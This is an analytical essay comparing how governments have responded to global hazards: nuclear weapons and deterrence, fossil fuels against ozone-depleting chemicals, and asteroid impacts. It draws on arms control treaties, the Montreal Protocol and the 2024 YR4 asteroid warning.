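Deterrence also changed what nuclear weapons offered a government. A government that believes in deterrence can accept scientists' warnings about the horror of nuclear war and still think the weapons make it safer, because that horror keeps enemies from attacking. Two enemies can deter each other, so this benefit is less exclusive than a monopoly. That left room for treaties that capped arsenals, but belief in deterrence made abolition look like giving up protection.

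It is hard to establish whether deterrence protects anyone. The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, but that is a single case, and luck may have played a part. Deudney notes that even arms control supporters within the deterrence camp worry about accidents, irrational decisions and crises that get out of hand. Lewis-Jones cites fifteen war games in which the United States and China fought over Taiwan, three of which ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. War games can't measure how likely such a war is, but experienced players failed to prevent one in those three games.

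### Why the weapons stayed

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's theory to explain why states adopted the bomb and why they still have it. Part of its explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, in which people can still change course while a technology is new but don't yet agree on what it will do. By the time they agree, the technology has become hard to give up. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, while others saw no threat to humanity or no need for extraordinary measures. Soviet leaders were still arguing about the danger in 1954, when Premier Georgy Malenkov said that a new world war would mean the end of civilization. His colleagues objected, and within weeks he said instead that such a war would destroy capitalism.

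By the time the danger was widely accepted, both superpowers had laboratories, bomber and missile forces, alliances and careers that depended on nuclear weapons. These commitments explain why the arsenals persisted better than they explain the failure to reach an agreement in 1946. When Baruch presented his plan that year, the United States had only a handful of bombs and the Soviet project was unfinished. Both programs would have been easier to abandon then than later, but neither government gave up its own.

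The other part of the article's argument is that most of the benefit of nuclear weapons goes to citizens and leaders alive now, while much of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and later generations. People widely believe that the weapons make major wars rarer, but a war that did break out would be far worse. Keeping them could therefore be a good selfish bet for each generation but terrible for all generations together.

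Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war is 1% every year. A president who serves four years faces about a 4% chance of one, and people looking 30 years ahead face a 26% chance. Over a century the chance is 63%, and if the annual risk never changes, a war will eventually happen. The chance that it happens after the first 30 years is 74%, so most of the danger lies beyond the period that people deciding now consider. If 30 years pass without a war, the next generation faces the same 26% chance and the same temptation to carry on.

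The public doesn't seem to make this calculation deliberately. According to *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, surveys during the Cold War and since have found that many Americans and Russians think a nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. The article cites two explanations from a 1986 study by Howard Schuman and colleagues. People saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were already hurting them. They also felt they could do nothing about nuclear war. The article suggests that politicians, particularly those with limited terms, see it in much the same way.

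Neither explanation depends on the strategic prize. Voters who think the danger is distant and feel powerless would neglect it even if the bomb brought their country nothing. The prize explains why governments wanted the weapons, and the surveys help explain why so few voters punished them for it.

Lewis-Jones explains the attachment differently. He argues that deterrence can't be a policy of survival, since its failure could end the state. Nuclear powers must instead be seeking what he calls *ontological security*, a stable sense of who they are. A country that has long defined itself as a nuclear power, and its enemy as a threat to its way of life, is reassured by the routine of deterring that enemy, even though the routine puts it in physical danger. Disarmament would upset that identity. He cites as an example NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance for as long as nuclear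 weapons exist.

A government can risk its survival by keeping nuclear weapons because it thinks disarming would be riskier still, so the danger alone doesn't show that it keeps them for reasons of identity. NATO's declaration is also conditional on other states' weapons, as it would be if the alliance simply feared them. But identity may help explain cases that security explains less well. Bevin's wish for a flag on the bomb is easier to understand as a wish about what kind of country Britain was.

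Lock-in and identity do not always make states keep nuclear weapons. Deudney points out that many states could build them with reasonable effort but have renounced them, and that several have given up weapons or programmes they already had. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, as the war on its borders wound down and its government prepared for the end of apartheid. This case fits both theories, because few groups have a stake in a small secret arsenal and little public identity is attached to it. It also shows that a strategic prize can lose its value when the threat that motivated it recedes.

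### Two partial successes

Unlike Baruch's plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave states incentives to forgo nuclear weapons. Members without these weapons promise not to acquire them, and they accept inspections. In return, they keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, with help in developing it, and the five recognized nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

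The treaty thus lets states share the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology in electricity, medicine and research, while most of them forgo the bomb. It also makes the bomb less attractive, because a country has less to fear from neighbours that have accepted inspections. For the many members that never built a power reactor, that assurance probably mattered more than the technology.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American and Soviet protection also gave allies a reason not to build their own, and bombs are expensive. The treaty did not solve the problem that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had identified, because it left enrichment plants and reactors under national control, subject to inspection. India, which never joined, made its first nuclear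 explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The long dispute over Iran is about enrichment that Iran calls civilian.

In 1983 the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for months and bring freezing temperatures to much of the Northern Hemisphere, an effect known as nuclear winter. A country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack and suffered no retaliation might still starve, which would take away the gain from striking first. In the two-state game, this increases the attacker's expected losses from acting alone.

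Other climate scientists soon found milder cooling, and researchers still dispute the size of the effect because it depends on how much burns and how high the smoke rises. In a 2022 study that Lewis-Jones cites, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine.

Research on nuclear winter may have influenced policy. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled it as a strong stimulus to act, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986. But leaders' recollections tend to be self-serving, and the largest cuts came as the Cold War ended and the rivalry faded. The prospect of nuclear winter also left the weapons' appeal as a deterrent intact. It makes using them in large numbers ruinous, while believers in deterrence want them in order to prevent their use. Gorbachev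 and Ronald Reagan did discuss abolishing all nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986. The talks failed because Reagan wouldn't confine his planned missile defences, another form of protection, to the laboratory.

The other agreements on Deudney's list fit this pattern. States had little to lose by accepting bans on nuclear weapons in Antarctica, on the seabed and in orbit, and a series of American-Soviet treaties limited arsenals without ending deterrence.

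### Arms control in late 2026

The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. Signed in 2010, it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by a group that campaigns for disarmament, blames President Donald Trump for rejecting the offer and making no attempt to negotiate a successor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China.

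For a few days after New START expired, the two sides seemed to have a stopgap. Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), recorded just after the expiry, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Whatever came of it, no formal talks followed. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue because Washington was holding out for a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

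The United States and Russia also know less about each other's forces than they used to. Neither still publishes totals for the weapons that New START limited, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Russian state media reported that a Russian envoy had accused the United States of preparing to put stored warheads back on its missiles and bombers (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). The accusation is self-serving, but it is harder for Washington to refute without a treaty or published figures.

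The NPT is also under strain. Its review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to disputes over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran objected that the conference would not condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under international inspection. Those attacks are a bad sign for a government deciding whether the treaty's exchange is worth keeping, because neither membership nor inspections protected Iran. Many states, however, wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its inspection agreement.

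On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) notes that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two.

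The leaders' statements that day resembled the contest of 1946. Xi called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles over humanity and said that states should eventually destroy them all. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also quotes Trump as saying that China wanted a cut of 2,000 American weapons in return for halting its build-up. Trump said that a country needs only "about ten", but that such a reduction was "a hard thing to do for me". In a small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

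## Fossil fuels and ozone-depleting chemicals

Unlike the destructive power of a bomb, the carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas is an unwanted by-product. So was the damage from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. These gases come from many countries and stay in the air for decades or longer, so the harm builds up slowly and reaches people who had no part in causing it. Governments have almost eliminated CFCs, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025.

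Fossil fuels and CFCs differed far more in their benefits than in their dangers. To give up CFCs, countries had to find other ways to keep food cold and clean circuit boards, but if they had given up fossil fuels in the 1980s, they would have lost most of their energy.

### Coal, oil and state power

A barrel of oil holds about 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy. A labourer does perhaps 0.6 kilowatt-hours of work in a day, so an engine that wastes two-thirds of the energy still gets the equivalent of more than 900 days of labour from one barrel. Coal gave nineteenth-century Britain the same kind of advantage, powering its mills, ironworks and railways, and later its warships.

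Oil then became a military necessity. In 1914 the British government bought a controlling share of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure fuel for a navy that was converting from coal. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 after Washington cut off its oil, and Germany sent an army towards the Caucasus oilfields in 1942. Producers can also use fuel to pressure their customers, as Arab states did in 1973 and Russia did to Europe in 2022.

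Still, fossil fuels are a less exclusive prize than a nuclear monopoly. Most countries can buy them, and a country's power stations remain useful when its neighbour builds some too. Much of the benefit also goes to ordinary people, through heating, transport and jobs, so a government that restricts these fuels has to answer to its own voters as well as compete with its rivals.

The harm from carbon dioxide comes later and is spread across the world. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes emitted warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. A country that emits a billion tonnes a year, roughly as much as Japan, therefore adds less than 0.0005 °C annually. It keeps nearly all the benefit of the energy, and a leader who stopped the emissions tomorrow would notice no change in the weather.

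### Climate change as a security question

Britain brought climate change before the UN Security Council for the first time in April 2007. The forum mattered because the Council can impose binding measures on every UN member, while any of its five permanent members can veto them. China replied that the Council lacked the expertise. Pakistan, speaking for a bloc of developing countries, objected that the Council was taking over the work of UN bodies in which every state has a voice.

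Small island states wanted the Council to act. In 2011 the president of Nauru told it that climate change was as great a threat as nuclear proliferation or terrorism. The Council agreed only on a statement that climate change might, in the long run, aggravate existing threats to peace. Germany prepared a resolution in 2020 but dropped it because the Trump administration opposed it.

Ireland and Niger tried again in 2021. Their draft asked the UN Secretary-General to make climate-related risks central to UN strategies for preventing conflict. China, India and Russia objected jointly. The sponsors tried to win them over in meetings, according to Security Council Report (2021), a group that follows the Council's work. Before the vote, the sponsors also dropped a request that the Secretary-General consider appointing a special representative on the subject.

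On 13 December, twelve Council members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained, so Russia's vote was a veto. The record of the meeting, the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*, gives their reasons. Russia thought the text would distract from the real causes of conflict in particular countries. India argued that the Council does not work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries, and that rich states were trying to avoid paying the money they had promised. China's delegate used the theory's own term, stressing the need to avoid the "securitization" of climate issues, which could give developed countries new excuses to shirk their responsibilities.

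These objections could have been a cover for fossil fuel interests. Russia drew over a third of its federal revenue from oil and gas that year, and China and India burn more coal than any other countries. But the United States, the largest producer of both oil and gas, voted for the draft, and so did Norway, a major exporter. After the veto, SIPRI pointed out that Russia had just accepted a decision on climate and security at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which suggests that Russia was partly objecting to the forum itself.

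Countries could easily vote for the draft because it didn't require them to burn less coal or sell less oil. Kenya's delegate, who supported it, complained that some of its strongest backers had resisted commitments at the climate talks in Glasgow a month earlier. The draft dealt with the danger of war in fragile states, rather than treating humanity as the referent object. Crisis Group, an organization that studies conflicts, found notably high support among countries in the Sahel, south of the Sahara, where the Council had already recognized the problem.

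Campaigners had meanwhile persuaded more than 2,000 national and local authorities to declare a "climate emergency", beginning with a suburban council in Melbourne in 2016. These declarations seldom brought extraordinary measures. Canada's House of Commons passed one on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline it owned.

### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

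In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, setting off a chain reaction that would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer only three years before. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, assured a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), an American legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties.

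American consumers believed the chemists anyway and soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except for essential uses. The United States had accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, much of it in spray cans, and replacing the propellant cost very little.

European governments refused to follow. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. When the United States began pressing for an international agreement in 1983, it asked other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols, as it had already done. The Europeans offered to cap production capacity, and their companies already had plenty of spare capacity. Each side proposed a limit that required no new sacrifice from itself, and by the end of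 1984 the talks were stuck.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. The "hole" alarmed the public and let negotiators point to damage that had already happened, although scientists did not establish until 1988 that CFCs were the main cause.

### DuPont and the missing substitutes

In 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs as a precaution, though it still saw no immediate danger. At the time, the company made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, according to *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986), in the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News.

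One explanation is that DuPont stood to gain. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other companies a new, more lucrative market in alternatives. They also consider the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation important. If the United States acted alone, foreign competitors could keep selling CFCs, so an American producer had good reason to want a treaty. European officials suspected that American companies had already secretly developed substitutes.

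The suspicion was exaggerated. DuPont said in a position statement that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone enough reason to start producing alternatives. With the right incentives, it expected to supply them in volume in about five years, after testing them for toxicity and building factories. Even after the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that replacements for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. CFCs brought in $2.7 billion a year worldwide but made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales.

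Even so, DuPont changed its position reluctantly. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, accuses the company of suspending its research on alternatives to CFCs once Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 and the threat of regulation receded. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, an expert panel found that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

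### The American calculation

Within the Reagan administration, the EPA wanted deep cuts, but the budget office doubted they were worthwhile. According to Sunstein, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers largely settled the matter by finding that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even by industry's estimate. Both the Council and the EPA expected ozone depletion to cause over 5 million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165.

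Sunstein argues that action on climate later failed because the same kind of calculation gave the opposite result. The EPA published its estimates for the Montreal Protocol in 1988. In 2000, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer produced influential estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions.

| Estimate for the United States | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
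|---|---|---|
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit if all members comply | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if the United States acts alone | $1,363 billion | About zero |

On these figures, the ozone treaty would bring Americans benefits worth about 170 times its cost, and the ratio would still be 65 if the United States cut CFCs alone. The United States was therefore in the position of a state in the two-state game that does best by holding back whatever its rival does, and it faced no prisoner's dilemma over ozone. Kyoto, by contrast, would cost Americans 27 times what they gained.

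The exact ratios are unreliable because they depend on the value that economists put on a life and on how heavily they discount harm to later generations. Critics also thought the climate studies left out much of the damage. In a reply printed with *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008), a shorter version of the article, Daniel Magraw questions cost-benefit analysis as a method and suggests that other considerations may move governments. But officials did not need precise numbers to see that the Montreal Protocol was a very good deal for the United States and that the Kyoto Protocol looked like a bad one.

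Sears counted the ozone hole among the four issues that the great powers came to see as threats to humanity. Reagan spoke of the well-being of "all peoples of the world" when he signed the ratification, but the estimates that persuaded his administration were of American deaths and dollars. The policy also resembled riskification more than an emergency response, since it dealt with a long-term danger through gradual limits and had no enemy.

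### How the treaty worked

Delegates from 46 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The treaty required countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. An industry group estimated that this would cost the United States $1 billion or more by then, while scientists complained that the cuts were too small, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. Members later strengthened the treaty until it required a complete phase-out.

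The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect, and later had to stop exporting CFCs to them. The treaty also provided for bans on importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that hoped to profit by making CFCs while others gave them up would therefore lose customers as more countries joined.

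Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund to help them pay for the change. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. In November 2026 members agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for the next three years, about half of it carried over from earlier budgets. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

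The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly and unevenly. In its 2022 assessment, the UN expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment report is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) by NOAA, the American agency that monitors the ozone hole. The hole's size varies from year to year, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and estimates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger at the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

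The remaining leaks come partly from an exemption that still lets companies use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, on the assumption that hardly any escapes. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery* (2026) puts the losses at about 3.6% of production instead of the assumed 0.5%, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

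### Was ozone simply cheaper to fix?

The two prizes differ on all four of the properties that matter to the argument.

| Property | Fossil fuels | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Most of the world's energy and nearly all of its military fuel | A market worth $2.7 billion a year |
| Exclusiveness | Partial: most countries can buy fuel, but exporters can withhold it | Low for states, though companies competed for sales |
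| Timing | Benefits at once, most of the harm decades later, and deep lock-in | Benefits at once, but visible damage before the treaty |
| Separation from the hazard | Expensive until recently, and still hard for aircraft and steel | Easy in spray cans, and possible within years in most other uses |

A sceptic could reply that the idea of a prize adds nothing here, because governments dealt with ozone-depleting chemicals and not fossil fuels simply because the first problem was cheaper to solve. The two explanations are largely the same. The cost of fixing a hazard is the benefit a country gives up, less whatever a substitute can replace, so it is already determined by how large the prize is and how easily it can be separated from the hazard. The argument about prizes adds something only if an advantage over rivals makes states hold on to a technology more tightly than its ordinary economic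 value would.

The history of climate policy gives limited support to that stronger claim. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. The second condition was about competitors, above all China, but a senator with no interest in the balance of power could also have wanted it, for fear that factories and jobs would move abroad and take their emissions with them. American officials did not need to consider military strength to see Kyoto as a bad deal.

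Another possibility is that people neglect climate change because it is slow and hard to picture, while skin cancer is easy to imagine. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs, help to test this. They don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so their harm is as slow and invisible as that of carbon dioxide. Members of the Montreal Protocol nevertheless agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to phase them down. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), and WMO expects the agreement to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

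In the United States, President Donald Trump signed a law to cut HFCs in 2020, with the support of American manufacturers who were ready to sell the replacements, and the Senate approved the Kigali agreement two years later. Much the same political system that had refused to limit carbon dioxide accepted limits on another greenhouse gas when little depended on it and substitutes were available. That counts against the idea that the form of a hazard decides whether governments limit it. The case cannot show whether governments resist limits because of ordinary cost or because of lost strategic advantage, since giving up HFCs involved little of either.

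The cost of a substitute also isn't fixed in advance. Protecting the ozone layer became cheap partly because governments required it. In 1986 DuPont was waiting for incentives before it would build factories to make substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol provided them.

### When the replacement becomes the prize

Something similar has happened to fossil fuels, later and on a much larger scale. According to the research firm BloombergNEF, the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack fell from over $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $108 in 2025. Solar panel prices fell by roughly 90% over a similar period. Subsidies in Germany, the United States and elsewhere created early demand, and Chinese companies then cut costs by manufacturing in enormous quantities.

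China installed about 315 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, more than the United States has ever installed. About half of the new vehicles its manufacturers sold that year were electric or plug-in hybrid. China also makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and about three-quarters of its batteries.

National self-interest is enough to explain China's shift towards electric cars and solar power. China imports more than 70% of its oil, much of it through straits that a hostile navy could close, whereas electric cars can run on power generated domestically. Exporting batteries and solar panels also brings income and influence. The national narrative, in which a country must get ahead of its rivals and depend less on them, therefore favours replacing fossil fuels. A government that replaces them to gain power can also reduce the danger to humanity.

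But coal is also a domestic source of energy for China, which makes it secure. After power shortages in 2021, the government approved a wave of new coal plants, and nearly 80 gigawatts of them began operating in 2025. In early 2026, China's electricity industry association forecast that solar capacity would overtake coal capacity during the year. However, coal plants can run at night, and coal still supplies over half of the country's electricity. China's carbon dioxide emissions were roughly flat in 2025. The search for security has given China a much stronger reason to replace imported oil than to give up its own coal.

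The new prize may also be worth less to companies than to the state. Chinese solar manufacturers built so many factories that prices collapsed and the largest companies lost billions of dollars. In April 2026 the government ended the tax rebate on solar exports, partly to discourage manufacturers from selling at a loss.

The United States has chosen to defend its position in the older industry. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump declared a national energy emergency. The order described inadequate energy supply as a threat to national security and defined energy to include oil, gas, coal and uranium, but not wind or solar power. The following month he created a National Energy Dominance Council. In July the European Union promised to buy $750 billion of American energy over three years as part of a trade deal, which gave Washington a concrete gain from the policy.

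Unlike most declared climate emergencies, this one led to unusual measures. The Interior Department announced that it would finish some environmental reviews in about 28 days instead of two years. The Energy Department used emergency powers to keep open coal plants that their owners had planned to close. Congress ended the tax credit for electric cars bought after September 2025.

The administration also withdrew official recognition of the hazard. In January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. In February the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and abolished the vehicle emission limits based on it. The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gave it no power to set such limits. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in court.

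Cheaper substitutes have not yet made international agreement easy. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended in November 2026 without agreement on a proposed "pact". Countries don't need a pact to buy solar panels, and many poorer countries have bought them because they are cheaper than imported fuel. In Pakistan, households and businesses imported so many panels that demand for power from the national grid fell.

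Rivalry over the technologies that replace fossil fuels can slow their spread, though. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100%, and the European Union added its own duties. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which most electric motors need, and of some battery technology. The governments were protecting their shares of the new prize, but their measures made it more expensive for some people to stop burning oil.

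## Asteroids

Companies made money from CFCs, but nobody profits from an asteroid impact. Although some asteroids contain valuable metals, a country could mine them without letting them hit Earth. Impacts are therefore the clearest case of a hazard without a prize. If the argument about prizes is right, even rival governments should find it easy to cooperate to prevent them.

The harm an asteroid does depends mostly on its size. One about 19 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and sent more than 1,000 people to hospital, mostly with injuries from broken glass. Byers and Boley (2023) estimate in *Planetary Defence* that an asteroid more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a whole region, strikes about once every 30,000 years. Asteroids more than a kilometre across, the only ones that threaten humanity as a whole, strike about once every 500,000 years.

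### How planetary defence works

Planetary defence begins with a survey. Telescopes repeatedly photograph the same parts of the sky, and software picks out points of light that move against the stars. By 2023 astronomers had found well over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, but only about 30% of those between 140 metres and a kilometre.

A few nights of observations give only a rough orbit. Astronomers send their measurements to a public clearing house, the Minor Planet Center, and three groups in the United States and Europe independently use them to calculate where the asteroid might go. The chance of an impact is roughly the share of possible orbits in which the asteroid hits Earth.

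To prevent an impact, a spacecraft has to change an asteroid's speed slightly, so that the asteroid crosses Earth's path a few minutes early or late. Byers and Boley give a rule of thumb for shifting its path by one Earth radius, which is roughly enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. The speed must change by 3.5 centimetres per second divided by the number of years left before the impact. That is 3.5 millimetres per second with ten years' warning and ten times as much with one year.

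NASA tested this method on 26 September 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft at about 6 kilometres per second into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA's minimum for success was 73 seconds. The asteroid's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, and debris flying off the surface contributed more to this change than the spacecraft itself did. By the rule of thumb, the same change in speed would have to come about 13 years before an impact to shift an asteroid's path by one Earth radius.

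### Who gives the warning and who decides

In December 2013 the UN General Assembly welcomed recommendations to set up two groups. One of them, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), connects the observatories and institutions that track asteroids, and issues a warning if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. IAWN had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The signatories, all of which must share what they find, include the American and Chinese space agencies and an observatory of the Russian Academy of Sciences.

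The other group, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG, pronounced "same page"), consists of space agencies, including those of the United States, Europe, Russia and China. It considers possible missions if the chance of impact is above 1% and the asteroid is larger than 50 metres. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2019), SMPAG makes recommendations by consensus, its members pay their own costs, and its recommendations are not binding. The Outer Space Institute, a Canadian research group, thinks this informality suits agencies whose governments distrust each other.

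Neither group can order a mission, so governments would have to decide whether to launch one, acting alone, together or through the UN Security Council. SMPAG's legal experts concluded in *Information by the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2021) that international law does not oblige a state to protect others from an asteroid. Byers and Boley disagree, because so many national laws and treaties contain a duty to rescue people in danger. They expect countries with space programmes to help anyway, since an impact elsewhere would hurt their own economies, their voters would demand action, and they would want the practice.

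### The asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile reported a new asteroid, 2024 YR4. By late January, the three groups calculating its orbit agreed that the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%. On 29 January, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning, putting the chance at 1.3%. It informed the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which notified every UN member state.

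IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) estimated that the asteroid was 40 to 90 metres wide and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact points lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia.

| Date | Estimated chance of hitting Earth | Response |
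|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | IAWN issues its warning |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets online and decides it is too early to act |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG meets in Vienna and finds it premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Astronomers keep observing |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN withdraws its warning the next day |

The chance rose before it fell because the observations improved. If astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earths long, and Earth is on that line, the chance of an impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. Once the line shrinks until it no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

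NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) did much of the work. NASA coordinated the International Asteroid Warning Network, ESA chaired the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, and both calculated the asteroid's orbit. China's space agency attended the meeting in Vienna, but Russia's is not on the attendance list. In the same weeks, a Chinese government agency advertised planetary defence jobs for graduates, and newspapers linked the recruitment to the asteroid.

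For another year, 2024 YR4 seemed to have a chance of hitting the Moon instead. NASA raised its estimate of that chance from 3.8% to 4.3% in June 2025, after observations by the James Webb Space Telescope. The telescope found the asteroid again in February 2026, and NASA (2026) ruled out an impact, predicting that the asteroid would pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that it is about 61 metres wide and cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

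### Cooperation at a low price

Governments never treated 2024 YR4 as a threat to humanity. It could have destroyed a city, so the people in danger were those along its possible path. Nobody asked for emergency powers or unusual spending. Officials applied thresholds they had agreed on years earlier and waited for better data. This response was closer to riskification than to macrosecuritization. Byers and Boley point out that space agencies and observatories do this work and that foreign ministries have paid it little attention.

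Planetary defence is also cheap. NASA's DART mission cost about $325 million, and the agency requested roughly $277 million for planetary defence in 2025, about 1% of its budget. By contrast, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine nuclear states spent about $100 billion on nuclear weapons in 2024.

The low spending on asteroids may be reasonable, because large impacts are so rare. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, averaged the deaths from a global impact catastrophe over the roughly 500,000 years between such events and got about 3,000 a year, compared with about 3 million a year from smoking at the time. Astronomers have since found nearly all the asteroids large enough to cause such a catastrophe, and none of the known ones is due to hit Earth in the next century.

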